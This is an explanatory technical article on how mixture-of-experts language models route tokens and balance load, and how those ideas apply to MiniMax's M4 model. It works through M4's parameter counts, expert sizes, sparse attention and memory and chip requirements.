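# MiniMax M4: a 2.74-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 66 billion parameters per token

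## How mixture-of-experts models work and how their sparsity is measured

MiniMax M4 is a large language model that the Chinese AI company MiniMax released on 3 December 2026. It accepts text, images and video, and can process up to a million tokens (words, fragments of words or small pieces of other data) at a time. MiniMax says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that a model stores, but M4 uses only 66 billion of them for each token. This is because it has a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them.

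So far M4 is available only through MiniMax's own services. The company plans to publish the weights, meaning the model's parameters, after internal and third-party safety evaluations that it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). It had not published them as of 6 December. Until it does, the figures for M4's architecture are MiniMax's own unverified claims. Outsiders cannot reproduce them without the weights, according to Park's *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's technical report.

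### From one feed-forward network to many

Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one basic plan. Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention comes first and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network (FFN), a few large matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, then transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some normalization, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the layer as

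u = Attention(h) + h

h′ = FFN(u) + u

where h is the vector that enters the layer and h′ the one that leaves it. Because of the added h and u, each step adjusts the vector instead of replacing it.

In an ordinary, dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network, so enlarging that network increases the computation for every token. An MoE layer keeps attention unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward network with N networks of the same form, called experts. It also adds a router, a small learned component that scores the experts for each token and selects the highest-scoring ones. The experts and router are trained together, and any specialization among the experts comes from training rather than from assigned subjects. Each MoE layer has its own experts and router, so a token's route can change from layer to layer.

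Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s, when the mixture was usually the whole model. Today's sparse layer goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which placed it between the recurrent layers of a pre-transformer language model. One experiment raised the number of experts to 4,096 while keeping four active and holding computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add steps per token. The largest model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 24 percent lower than that of baseline models with the same computation.

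Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the mixture-of-experts layer for transformers and built models of up to a trillion parameters. They hypothesized that the parameter count matters independently of the amount of arithmetic per token, and so is worth scaling separately. M4 is a later and larger application of that idea, with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which it uses 66 billion per token.

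### Routing one token

The router begins with a raw score for each expert. Expert i has a learned vector eᵢ of the same length as the token's vector u, and its raw score is the dot product zᵢ = u · eᵢ, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. A gating function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) lists two main choices:

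softmax: sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

sigmoid: sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Softmax scores add up to 1 across all the experts, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall, whereas a sigmoid score depends on that expert alone. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report on the M2 family, MiniMax chose sigmoid for M2, M4's predecessor, because this independence lets several experts score highly at once and makes routing change more smoothly during training. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) also got better results from sigmoid than from softmax in the small test models they trained for *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*.

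Next comes top-k selection. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and gives all the others a weight of zero. The networks with zero weight never run, and this is where the whole saving in computation comes from. The kept scores usually go through a normalization so that they sum to 1:

gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the k kept scores)

Shazeer and colleagues got the same effect by applying softmax after the selection. Dai and colleagues used the softmax scores unchanged.

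Many designs add a shared expert, which processes every token without any decision by the router. The experts that depend on the router's choice then go by the name of routed experts. The layer's output is

h′ = u + FFN_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(u)

with the sum running over the k selected experts.

Take a layer with eight routed experts and k = 2, and suppose that one token produces these invented raw scores:

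| Expert | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The router selects experts 6 and 2 with either function, because both functions preserve the order of the raw scores. Normalized softmax gives expert 6 a weight of 0.65 and expert 2 a weight of 0.35, while normalized sigmoid gives them 0.52 and 0.48. For example, if one number in the token's vector enters as 1.0, and at that position expert 6 outputs 2.0, expert 2 outputs −1.0 and the shared expert outputs 0.5, then the result with the softmax weights is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.65 × 2.0 + 0.35 × (−1.0) = 2.45. The other six experts don't run for this token, so they add nothing to the result and use no computation.

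The weights also let the router learn. Selecting the top k experts gives gradient-based training no signal, but the layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, and training can raise or lower that weight depending on whether the expert's contribution helped. Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a router needs at least two active experts to learn anything useful, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. Their design has to use the softmax score as the weight without renormalizing it over the selected experts, because with k = 1 a renormalized weight would always equal 1 and give the router no training signal.

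### Why routers collapse, and two remedies

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and explained it as a feedback loop in which an expert that gets more tokens trains faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more tokens. The other experts take up memory but learn little.

Uneven load also slows the model, because large models spread their experts over many chips and a layer cannot finish until the busiest chip has finished. The Switch Transformer capped the number of tokens per expert at an even share plus some slack. Tokens above the cap skipped the experts and went on to the next layer unchanged. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 percent of tokens dropped this way, but only with a method to keep the load even.

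Their method was an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training minimizes along with the model's prediction error. For N experts it is

α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average softmax score that the router gave expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With eight perfectly balanced experts every f and P equals 1/8, and the expression comes to α × 8 × 8 × 1/64 = α. If one expert takes every token with a score of 1, it comes to 8α. The fractions fᵢ are counts, which training cannot adjust directly, so the pressure falls on the scores Pᵢ, and it is strongest for the experts with the most tokens.

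The penalty interferes with learning to predict text because it acts on the same parameters. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a conflict between balance and specialization, since the popular expert is sometimes the right one. Wang and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. Routing collapsed when α was small or zero, while a large α kept the load even but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

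Their alternative does not change the training objective. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero, and the router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ. After each batch of training data, the method lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, always by the same small step. Wang and colleagues settled on a step of 0.001. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses this distinction in its account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method in its V3 model.

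In the example above, suppose that the router uses sigmoid scores and that expert 2 has been overloaded for 150 batches in a row. Its bias is now −0.15, which lowers its selection score from 0.82 to 0.67. The router therefore selects expert 4 instead, which has a score of 0.71 and no bias. It computes the weights from the unbiased scores of experts 6 and 4, which gives 0.56 and 0.44.

The rule uses only past batches because a language model must predict each token without seeing the ones that follow, and a balancing method that uses the current text can break that condition. Wang and colleagues make this objection to a rival method, Expert Choice, in which each expert selects the tokens it processes. This guarantees perfect balance, but whether an expert selects a given token depends on which later tokens compete for the same place. They calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts,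 two of them active on average, this could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

To test the bias method, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and compared them with models that used an auxiliary loss of moderate strength. With the bias method, the busiest expert's load exceeded an even share by 4 percent at both sizes, compared with 72 percent in the 1-billion model and 52 percent in the 3-billion model with the auxiliary loss. Perplexity improved much less, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. The method's main advantage is therefore a far more even load without a loss of quality, though the direct evidence comes from small models, the larger of which is about 900 times smaller than M4.

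Developers of large models still adopted it, sometimes with changes. MiniMax's report on M2 describes training the biases jointly with the other parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted them with a separate counting rule. M2 also kept a much weaker auxiliary loss.

### Why designers moved to many small experts

Early MoE transformers often had 8 or 16 large experts per layer and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. With so few experts, each has to learn many unrelated kinds of knowledge. Tokens of every kind also need some common knowledge, so several experts learn the same things.

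Dai and colleagues addressed the first problem by cutting each expert into m smaller ones and selecting m times as many. The parameters and computation stay the same, but the number of possible combinations rises sharply. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has 4,426,165,368. To reduce the duplicated knowledge, they added a shared expert, a network that processes every token. It can hold what all tokens need, so the routed experts do not each have to learn it. They credit an earlier group with a prototype of the shared expert, built for engineering reasons. In their tests, a 2-billion-parameter model with both changes matched an older MoE design with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation.

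MiniMax later ran a cleaner comparison of expert size alone, described in its M2 report. Both models had 17.8 billion parameters, used 2 billion per token and trained on 500 billion tokens. One selected 2 of 32 experts, and the other selected 8 of 128 smaller ones. The model with smaller experts scored 24.1 against 19.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.5 against 29.7 on the programming test HumanEval. It led by 0.4 to 0.7 points on three other tests, which could be noise because the report gives only one score per design. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads the result as evidence that smaller experts can help at a fixed compute budget, by an amount that depends on the task.

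Communication between chips limits how finely experts can be split. When experts sit on different chips, each token's vector has to be sent to its experts and the results sent back. Shazeer and colleagues calculated that, for a simple expert, the ratio of computation to data sent equals the width of the expert's hidden layer. Splitting an expert into four makes each hidden layer a quarter as wide, so the chips have to exchange four times as much data for the same amount of computation.

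### Two measures of sparsity

A model is sparser when it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Two common measures of sparsity are the parameter ratio and the expert ratio. The parameter ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters, which are those used to process one token. For M4 it is 2,740 billion / 66 billion, or about 41.5. The expert ratio is the number of routed experts in a layer divided by the number each token uses. M4 has 384 routed experts per MoE layer and sends each text token to four of them, so its expert ratio is 96.

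The two numbers differ because routing touches only part of a model. Attention, the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back), the shared experts and any dense layers work on every token regardless of what the routers choose. Write A for these always-active parameters, R for the parameters in all the routed experts, and E for the expert ratio. Then

total = A + R

active = A + R / E

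M2, for example, has 229.9 billion parameters in total and 9.8 billion active, a parameter ratio of 23.5. It uses 8 of 256 experts, an expert ratio of 32. Solving the two equations gives R ≈ 227.2 billion and A ≈ 2.7 billion, though the split is approximate because developers do not all count embeddings in the same way. The always-active part is about 1 percent of M2's total parameters but more than a quarter of those it uses for each token.

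It also limits what sparser routing can achieve, because the active count can't drop below A however few experts a token uses. If M2 used four experts per token, its expert ratio would double to 64, but its active parameters would fall only to about 6.3 billion and its parameter ratio would rise to about 37.

The parameter ratio compares the number of parameters a model stores with the number it uses per token. The expert ratio, E, measures how thinly the routers spread tokens among the experts, with each expert receiving about b / E tokens from a batch of b. Chips are efficient when they apply the same parameters to many tokens at once, so a model with an expert ratio of 96 needs very large batches to run efficiently. With a batch of 9,600 tokens, each expert receives about 100.

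### Compute follows active parameters, memory follows total parameters

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes roughly four more, so training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each token. Generating text with a trained model takes only about two, because it needs only the forward pass.

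M2 was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 9.8 billion × 29.2 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dense model with M2's total size would have needed 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for the same data. That is 23.5 times as much, which is again the ratio of total to active parameters.

The rule underestimates total compute. It leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. When applied to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, it also omits everything that comes afterward. For M4, MiniMax used the equivalent of another 20 percent of pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to its score. The rule also excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments.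 FLOPs don't directly measure training time or cost, because a chip that is waiting for data performs no arithmetic but still costs money.

The memory needed to serve a mixture-of-experts model depends on its total parameter count. The next token may need any expert, so the system has to keep all of them within quick reach. At one byte per parameter, M2 takes up about 230 gigabytes, though a single token uses less than 10 gigabytes of that. Serving many users at once does not reduce the memory needed, because their tokens go to different experts. If the routers spread tokens evenly and independently, 100 tokens passing through one of M2's layers will use about 96 percent of its experts.

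The parameters are best stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast but scarce memory attached to an AI chip, where they share space with the KV cache. For each token, attention computes a key, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Its size depends on the attention design and the length of the text, not the number of experts, and each user's conversation needs its own cache. As Park explains, a larger model leaves less HBM for these caches, and long tasks make each cache bigger, so each chip can handle fewer requests at once. MiniMax names HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its use of compute during M4's development.

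## MiniMax M4: 384 experts in a layer, four used per token

M4 has 68 layers. The first 4 are dense and the other 64 are MoE layers. Each MoE layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and its router sends each text token to four of the routed experts. Between layers, each token is a vector of 7,168 numbers (the model's hidden size). These figures come from Park's summary of MiniMax's technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*.

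The whole stack therefore has 24,576 routed experts and 64 shared ones, and a text token passes through 320 of these 24,640 networks.

Other models also start with dense layers, as M4 does. Its predecessor M3 has three, according to LabIndex's *MiniMax M3*, an entry in an online catalog of models. Dai and colleagues kept the first layer of their 16-billion-parameter model dense because the load on experts in that layer took especially long to even out. MiniMax may have had the same reason.

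A vision encoder turns images and video into vectors, which then pass through the same attention and MoE layers as text. TrustList, a business directory, lists the encoder at 631 million parameters, about 0.02% of the model's total.

### The size of an expert

Park's description of the layers does not include the size of an expert, but the other figures are enough to infer it. As before, R stands for the parameters in all the routed experts and A for the parameters that every token uses. M4's expert ratio is 96, so

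2,740 billion = A + R

66 billion = A + R / 96

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2,674 billion = R × 95/96, so R is about 2,702 billion and A is about 38 billion. Dividing R among the 24,576 routed experts gives each about 110 million parameters.

The width of an expert follows if M4's experts have the form that is usual in recent language models, with three matrices. Two of the matrices each turn the token's vector into a vector of length w. The expert passes one of these through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other, number by number. The third matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Each matrix has 7,168 × w parameters, so

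3 × 7,168 × w ≈ 110 million

which makes w about 5,113. MiniMax rounded its headline numbers, so the true value could lie anywhere from about 5,102 to 5,124. Designers usually choose widths that are divisible by a fairly large power of two, because chips process matrices in blocks of such sizes. The only multiple of 32 in this range is 5,120. An expert of that width has 110,100,480 parameters.

The inferred width of 5,120, unlike the estimate of 110 million parameters per expert, depends on the three-matrix form. Published weights normally come with a configuration file that lists such dimensions, so M4's release should show the actual width.

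### Rebuilding the two headline numbers

M4's 24,640 experts have 110.1 million parameters each, which adds up to 2.71 trillion of the model's 2.74 trillion parameters. A text token uses 320 experts, with 35.2 billion parameters in total. Most of the other 31 billion parameters it uses must be in attention.

M4's attention mechanism, MSA2, has 128 heads, which are attention computations that run side by side. Each head forms its own query, a vector of 256 numbers that it compares with the keys of earlier tokens. All the heads share a single key per token, also 256 numbers long, and they use 192 of those numbers as the token's value. If each step uses one full matrix, a layer needs

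queries: 7,168 × 128 × 256 = 234.9 million parameters

shared key and value: 7,168 × 256 = 1.8 million

output: 128 × 192 × 7,168 = 176.2 million

This comes to 412.9 million. MSA2 also has a small index branch that selects the earlier tokens the heads will read. The branch has 16 query heads and one key head, each 128 numbers wide, and adds 15.6 million parameters per layer.

The rebuilt model then looks like this, in billions of parameters:

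| Component | Calculation | Total | Used per text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 64 layers × 384 × 110.1 million | 2,705.8 | 28.2 |
| Shared experts | 64 layers × 110.1 million | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Attention | 68 layers × 412.9 million | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Index branches | 68 layers × 15.6 million | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Routers | 64 layers × 384 × 7,168 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum, before rounding | | 2,742.2 | 64.5 |

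About 1.5 billion active parameters remain for the four dense feed-forward networks and the embeddings. M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, according to *MiniMax M2 Series 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese notes on M2's technical report. If M4 kept that vocabulary, a single embedding table would take 1.4 billion parameters and leave almost nothing for the dense networks. MiniMax may not count embeddings as active, in which case each dense network would have about 360 million parameters, slightly more than three experts. Alternatively, some attention matrices may be a little smaller than the calculation assumes.

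With two embedding tables of that size, the dense networks and the vision encoder, the total would be 2,747 billion, which is also close, though just above the range that rounds to 2.74 trillion. The rebuilt figures are therefore accurate to within a few billion parameters, which is enough to show how the parameters are distributed across the model.

The least certain assumption is that the queries use a full matrix. Some models save parameters with a low-rank projection, which shrinks the token's vector and then expands it. Shrinking it to 1,536 numbers, for example, would cut the query parameters from 234.9 million to 61.3 million per layer, or by 11.8 billion across the model. The dense networks and embeddings would then have to supply about 13 billion active parameters. Even if two embedding tables accounted for 2.9 billion of those, each dense network would have to be as large as 23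 or 24 experts. A query matrix at or near full size fits the published active count much better.

### Almost half of the active parameters are outside the experts

By this calculation, experts make up 53 percent of the parameters that M4 uses for a text token. Attention, including the index branches, makes up 44 percent of them but only about 1 percent of the model's total parameters.

This explains why M4's two measures of sparsity are so far apart. Write a for the share of active parameters that every token uses, which is A divided by the active count. The equations for total and active parameters then give

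parameter ratio = a + (1 − a) × expert ratio

For M2, a is about 0.28, so the formula gives a parameter ratio of 0.28 + 0.72 × 32, or roughly 23.5. For M4, a is about 0.57, which gives roughly 41.5. The expert ratio tripled, from 32 to 96, but the parameter ratio rose by a factor of only 1.8. If M4 had kept M2's value of a, its parameter ratio would be about 70.

As with M2, the always-active parameters limit what M4 could save by using fewer experts. Each routed expert used per layer adds 7 billion active parameters per token across the 64 MoE layers. With two experts instead of four, M4 would still use about 52 billion parameters per token, 21 percent fewer, and its parameter ratio would be 53. With eight, it would use 94 billion, for a ratio of 29.

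Attention takes a much larger share of parameters in M4 than in M2. M2 has about 44 million always-active parameters per layer in total, while M4 has almost 430 million in attention alone. Part of the increase comes from the hidden size, which grew from 3,072 to 7,168. That would make the attention matrices 5.4 times as large if everything else stayed in proportion. The rest comes from M4 having more or wider heads.

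MiniMax could make M4's attention matrices larger without using more memory for each conversation, though this requires more arithmetic per token. More than 99 percent of the parameters in the main attention computation are in the query and output matrices, and the KV cache stores neither queries nor outputs. For each token and layer, it stores the shared vector of 256 numbers and a small key for the index branch.

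### How the router chooses four experts

The number of ways to choose 4 experts out of 384 is

384 × 383 × 382 × 381 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 891,881,376

or about 892 million per layer. M2's routers choose 8 of 256, which allows about 410 trillion combinations. So M4 has more experts in each layer, the same number as Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but roughly 460,000 times fewer ways to combine them than M2.

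M4 goes against the trend toward many small experts per token. By the same method that gives 110 million parameters for an M4 expert, an M2 expert has about 14 million, if all 62 of M2's layers are MoE layers. M4's experts are nearly eight times as large, and each token uses half as many. Dai and colleagues argued that more combinations help experts specialize, and MiniMax's own test before M2 favored 8 small experts over 2 large ones. Neither shows that M4's choice was a mistake. Hundreds of trillions of combinations may be more than a model can use, and most of the gain from using eight experts instead of two may come from the first few added.

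MiniMax may have made the change to limit communication between chips. It could have split each of M4's experts in two and used 8 of 768, which would have kept the parameter counts the same and raised the number of combinations to about 3 × 10¹⁸. But M4 would then have had to send each token's vector to up to eight experts instead of four. M4 now sends up to 4 × 7,168 numbers per token in each of 64 layers, or 1.8 million in total, and receives as many back. M2 sends up to 8 × 3,072 numbers in each of 62 layers, or 1.5 million. M4 moves only about 20 percent more data per token than M2, while its routed experts do four times as much arithmetic. This would suit a company that wants to run one model on several kinds of chips, though MiniMax's stated design principles do not mention it.

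Some MoE designs also limit how many chips or machines a token can be sent to. It is unclear whether M4 does. Such a limit would matter less in M4 than in a model that uses more experts per token, because if each expert sits on one chip, a token's four routed experts can be on at most four chips.

Park also doesn't explain, in describing the layers, how M4's routers score the experts or how training balances the load. The best available guide is M2, which uses sigmoid scores, a bias for each expert and a weak auxiliary loss. MiniMax may well have kept all three, but that is a guess.

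Balance is harder to achieve at M4's expert ratio, whatever the method. Suppose a batch of 9,600 tokens reaches one layer and the router picks experts at random. In M4 each expert receives 100 tokens on average, but by chance the busiest of the 384 will receive about 130, or 30 percent more than its share. In M2 the average is 300 and the busiest expert receives about 350, or 16 percent more. Larger batches reduce this imbalance, as does placing several experts on each chip, since a busy expert will often share its chip with less busy ones. Adjusting how often the router picks each expert in the long run cannot remove the imbalance, because it arises even when every expert is equally likely to be picked.

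Park says M4 uses four routed experts per text token but gives no number for images and video. Park may just be being cautious, or image tokens may use a different number of experts. If they used two, M4 would process them with about 52 billion parameters. MiniMax's launch post gives 66 billion active parameters per token without distinguishing text from images, which suggests but doesn't prove that the number is the same for both.

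### From Text-01 to M4

MiniMax's earlier models did not become steadily larger or steadily sparser:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Parameter ratio | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01 and M1 | 456 | 45.9 | 9.9 | Lightning attention in a hybrid design |
| M2 | 229.9 | 9.8 | 23.5 | Full |
| M3 | About 428 | 23 | 18.6 | Sparse (MSA) |
| M4 | 2,740 | 66 | 41.5 | Sparse (MSA2) |

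MiniMax developed M1 from Text-01 as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both models accept up to a million tokens. They combine ordinary attention with lightning attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The computation needed for lightning attention grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length. MiniMax reported in M1's model card that M1 needed 25 percent as many FLOPs as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

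MiniMax changed both the size and the attention design of its models with M2. M2 has half as many parameters as M1 and uses about a fifth as many per token. It has 62 layers, and its 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February 2026 and M2.7 on 18 March 2026. They have the same parameter counts, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, so any improvement between them did not come from a larger model.

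M2 went back to full attention, in which every token can read all earlier ones, because alternatives that need less compute had lost accuracy in MiniMax's tests. Raschka describes a comparison with sliding-window attention, which lets a token read only a fixed stretch of recent text. On a task that required finding the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model scored 90 and the sliding-window model 72. The full-attention model also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests. MiniMax had practical reasons too. Attention that compresses earlier text into a summary can be sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and some implementations cannot easily reuse stored results when many requests begin with the same text. Coding agents benefit greatly from this reuse because they read the same program files repeatedly.

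M3, which MiniMax launched on 1 June 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, reduced the computation needed for attention in a different way. Its mechanism, MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but reads only some of them at each step. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores the blocks and selects 16, so attention covers 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2 percent of a million-token text. The model card on Hugging Face's *MiniMax M3* page reports that, at a million tokens, M3 reads a prompt 9 times as fast as M2 and generates text 15 times as fast. It also puts M3's computation per token at one-twentieth of M2's, even though M3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token. This is possible because comparing tokens accounts for most of the computation in full attention at such lengths.

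Sources disagree on how many experts M3 has. LabIndex lists 60 layers with 128 routed experts in each MoE layer, of which a token uses four, plus one shared expert. Others give 256 routed experts. With four in use, the expert ratio would be 32 for 128 experts and 64 for 256. M3's total and active parameter counts are compatible with either, because different sizes for the experts and the always-active part could produce the same totals.

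If LabIndex's count is right, M3 has the same expert ratio as M2 but a lower parameter ratio, because about 43 percent of its active parameters are always active, compared with 28 percent in M2. By the same count, MiniMax tripled the number of routed experts per layer from M3 to M4, while still sending each token to four routed experts and one shared expert. It also increased the number of MoE layers from 57 to 64 and nearly doubled the size of each expert, from about 57 million parameters to 110 million. Together these changes multiplied the routed parameters by about 6.5, while active parameters rose by a factor of only 2.9.

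### MiniMax's reasons for a sparser model

MiniMax's launch post explains why the company wanted a larger model but gives no specific reason for choosing 4 of 384 experts. MiniMax argues that larger models can solve more complex problems, and that a persistent shortage of compute makes very large ones hard to train. The post lists three design principles: M4 should run efficiently on different families of chips; MiniMax should design hardware use and software together to get as much as possible out of each chip; and efficiency in generating text matters as much as in training, because reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30 to 40 percent of the company's research and development compute.

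Greater sparsity is an obvious response to this situation. If M4 had M3's ratio of total to active parameters, 18.6, it would use about 147 billion parameters per token instead of 66 billion, and pretraining it on the same data would take about 2.2 times as much compute. Greater sparsity also saves compute during reinforcement learning, when the model generates a great deal of text while attempting tasks. M4 has six times as many parameters as M1 but uses only 44 percent more per token.

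It is harder to judge how much M4's extra experts improve its answers. MiniMax tested expert size before M2, but both models in that test had an expert ratio of 16, so the results don't show the effect of changing the ratio.

The design also needs a lot of HBM, which MiniMax describes as scarce. At the same precision, M4's parameters take up 12 times as much memory as M2's and more than 6 times as much as M3's. MiniMax accepted that increase and saved memory in the KV cache, which takes up a quarter as much space per token as in the previous generation.

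## What 2.74 trillion parameters demand of memory and chips

M4 needs all its experts in memory, even though a text token uses only four of the 384 routed experts in each layer. At 8 bits per parameter the weights take up 2.74 terabytes (TB), and at 4 bits 1.37 TB. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM for each graphics processor, counted here as one chip. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, one of the Chinese chips that run M4, has half as much, or 144 GB. The smallest numbers of chips that can hold the weights are therefore:

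| Bits per parameter | Weights | 950DT chips | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.48 TB | 39 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.74 TB | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.37 TB | 10 | 5 |

MiniMax released M3 in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models. In practice, 4-bit formats take up slightly more than 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's NVFP4, for example, adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, which would bring M4 to 1.54 TB and the minimum to 11 Huawei or 6 Nvidia chips.

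Older chips can work if they have enough memory between them. *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built machine that holds every expert of a much smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in NVFP4 and generates up to 184 tokens per second on code.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

Operators of large MoE models use expert parallelism, in which each chip stores only some of the experts in each layer. On 64 950DTs, each chip would hold 6 of M4's 384 routed experts per layer, which take 42 GB across all layers at 8 bits. If every chip also keeps a copy of the 38 billion always-active parameters, the weights fill 80 GB of its memory and leave 64 GB for everything else. On 32 chips, the weights would fill 123 GB per chip and leave only 21 GB. Doubling the number of chips therefore gives the whole system six times as much free memory.

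In each of M4's 64 MoE layers, the chips have to send tokens' vectors to the selected experts and then send the results back, so one pass through the model involves 128 exchanges between chips. At 100 tokens per second, with one token per pass, a pass has to finish within 10 milliseconds. That leaves less than 80 microseconds per exchange even if computation took no time, so the chips need very fast links.

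### Why a sparse model needs large batches

A chip must read an expert's weights from HBM in every pass, whether one token or a hundred need that expert. A GB300 can read 8 TB per second and perform about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Park puts the 950DT's memory bandwidth at half the GB300's, or 4 TB per second. MiniMax puts the 950DT's computing power at 13 percent of the GB300's, which is about 1.95 quadrillion operations per second if the comparison refers to 4-bit arithmetic.

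At 4 bits, one M4 expert takes up 55 megabytes, which a 950DT reads in about 14 microseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.11 microseconds. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for weights unless about 120 tokens share the expert.

A dense model can give its feed-forward networks 128 tokens with a batch of 128. At M4's expert ratio of 96, giving each routed expert as many takes a batch of

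128 × 96 = 12,288 tokens

A GB300 can do far more arithmetic than a 950DT for each byte it reads. M4 would need a batch of about 45,000 tokens, or about 470 per expert, to keep a GB300 busy. M4's sparsity therefore leaves less computing power unused on the 950DT than on the GB300.

Large batches are easy to fill during prefill, when the model reads a prompt, because it can process thousands of the prompt's tokens together. They are harder to fill during decoding, when the model generates new text. Each conversation normally contributes one token per pass because the next token depends on it. A decoding batch of 12,288 tokens therefore requires about 12,288 simultaneous conversations.

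### The KV cache becomes the bottleneck

M4's KV cache holds 256 numbers per token in each of the 68 layers, so at 8 bits it needs

256 × 68 = 17,408 bytes per token

or about 17 kilobytes. A text of a million tokens takes up 17.4 GB, not counting the index that M4 uses to search it.

If the 12,288 conversations averaged 100,000 tokens each, their caches would take up 21 TB, nearly eight times as much as the 8-bit weights. That would fill the HBM of 149 of the 950DT chips. An operator without that much HBM has to run fewer conversations at once. Each expert then receives fewer tokens per pass, and more of the chips' computing power goes unused.

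### How MSA2 shrinks the cache

M4's cache would be four times as large with MSA, M3's attention mechanism. MSA2 reduces it by using a single shared vector as both key and value for all 128 query heads. The model adds a token's position to the key by rotating pairs of numbers. M4 rotates only 64 of the vector's 256 numbers and uses the other 192 as the value. According to Park, MiniMax chose this because reversing the rotation to recover a value would introduce rounding errors at low precision.

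Like MSA, MSA2 reads only 2,048 tokens of the cache at each step, but its index branch selects them as 128 blocks of 16 tokens instead of 16 blocks of 128. The smaller blocks let M4 pick out relevant tokens scattered through a long text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that training pushed the scores of M3's index branch toward the attention that the main branch gave to the selected blocks.

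M4 combines every four consecutive index keys into one to keep the index small. At 8 bits, the index takes up about 2.2 GB for a million tokens, an eighth the size of the main cache. M4 also selects the blocks for each layer two layers ahead, which gives the system time to fetch them. But the selection uses the token's vector before two more layers have changed it, so it could miss relevant blocks.

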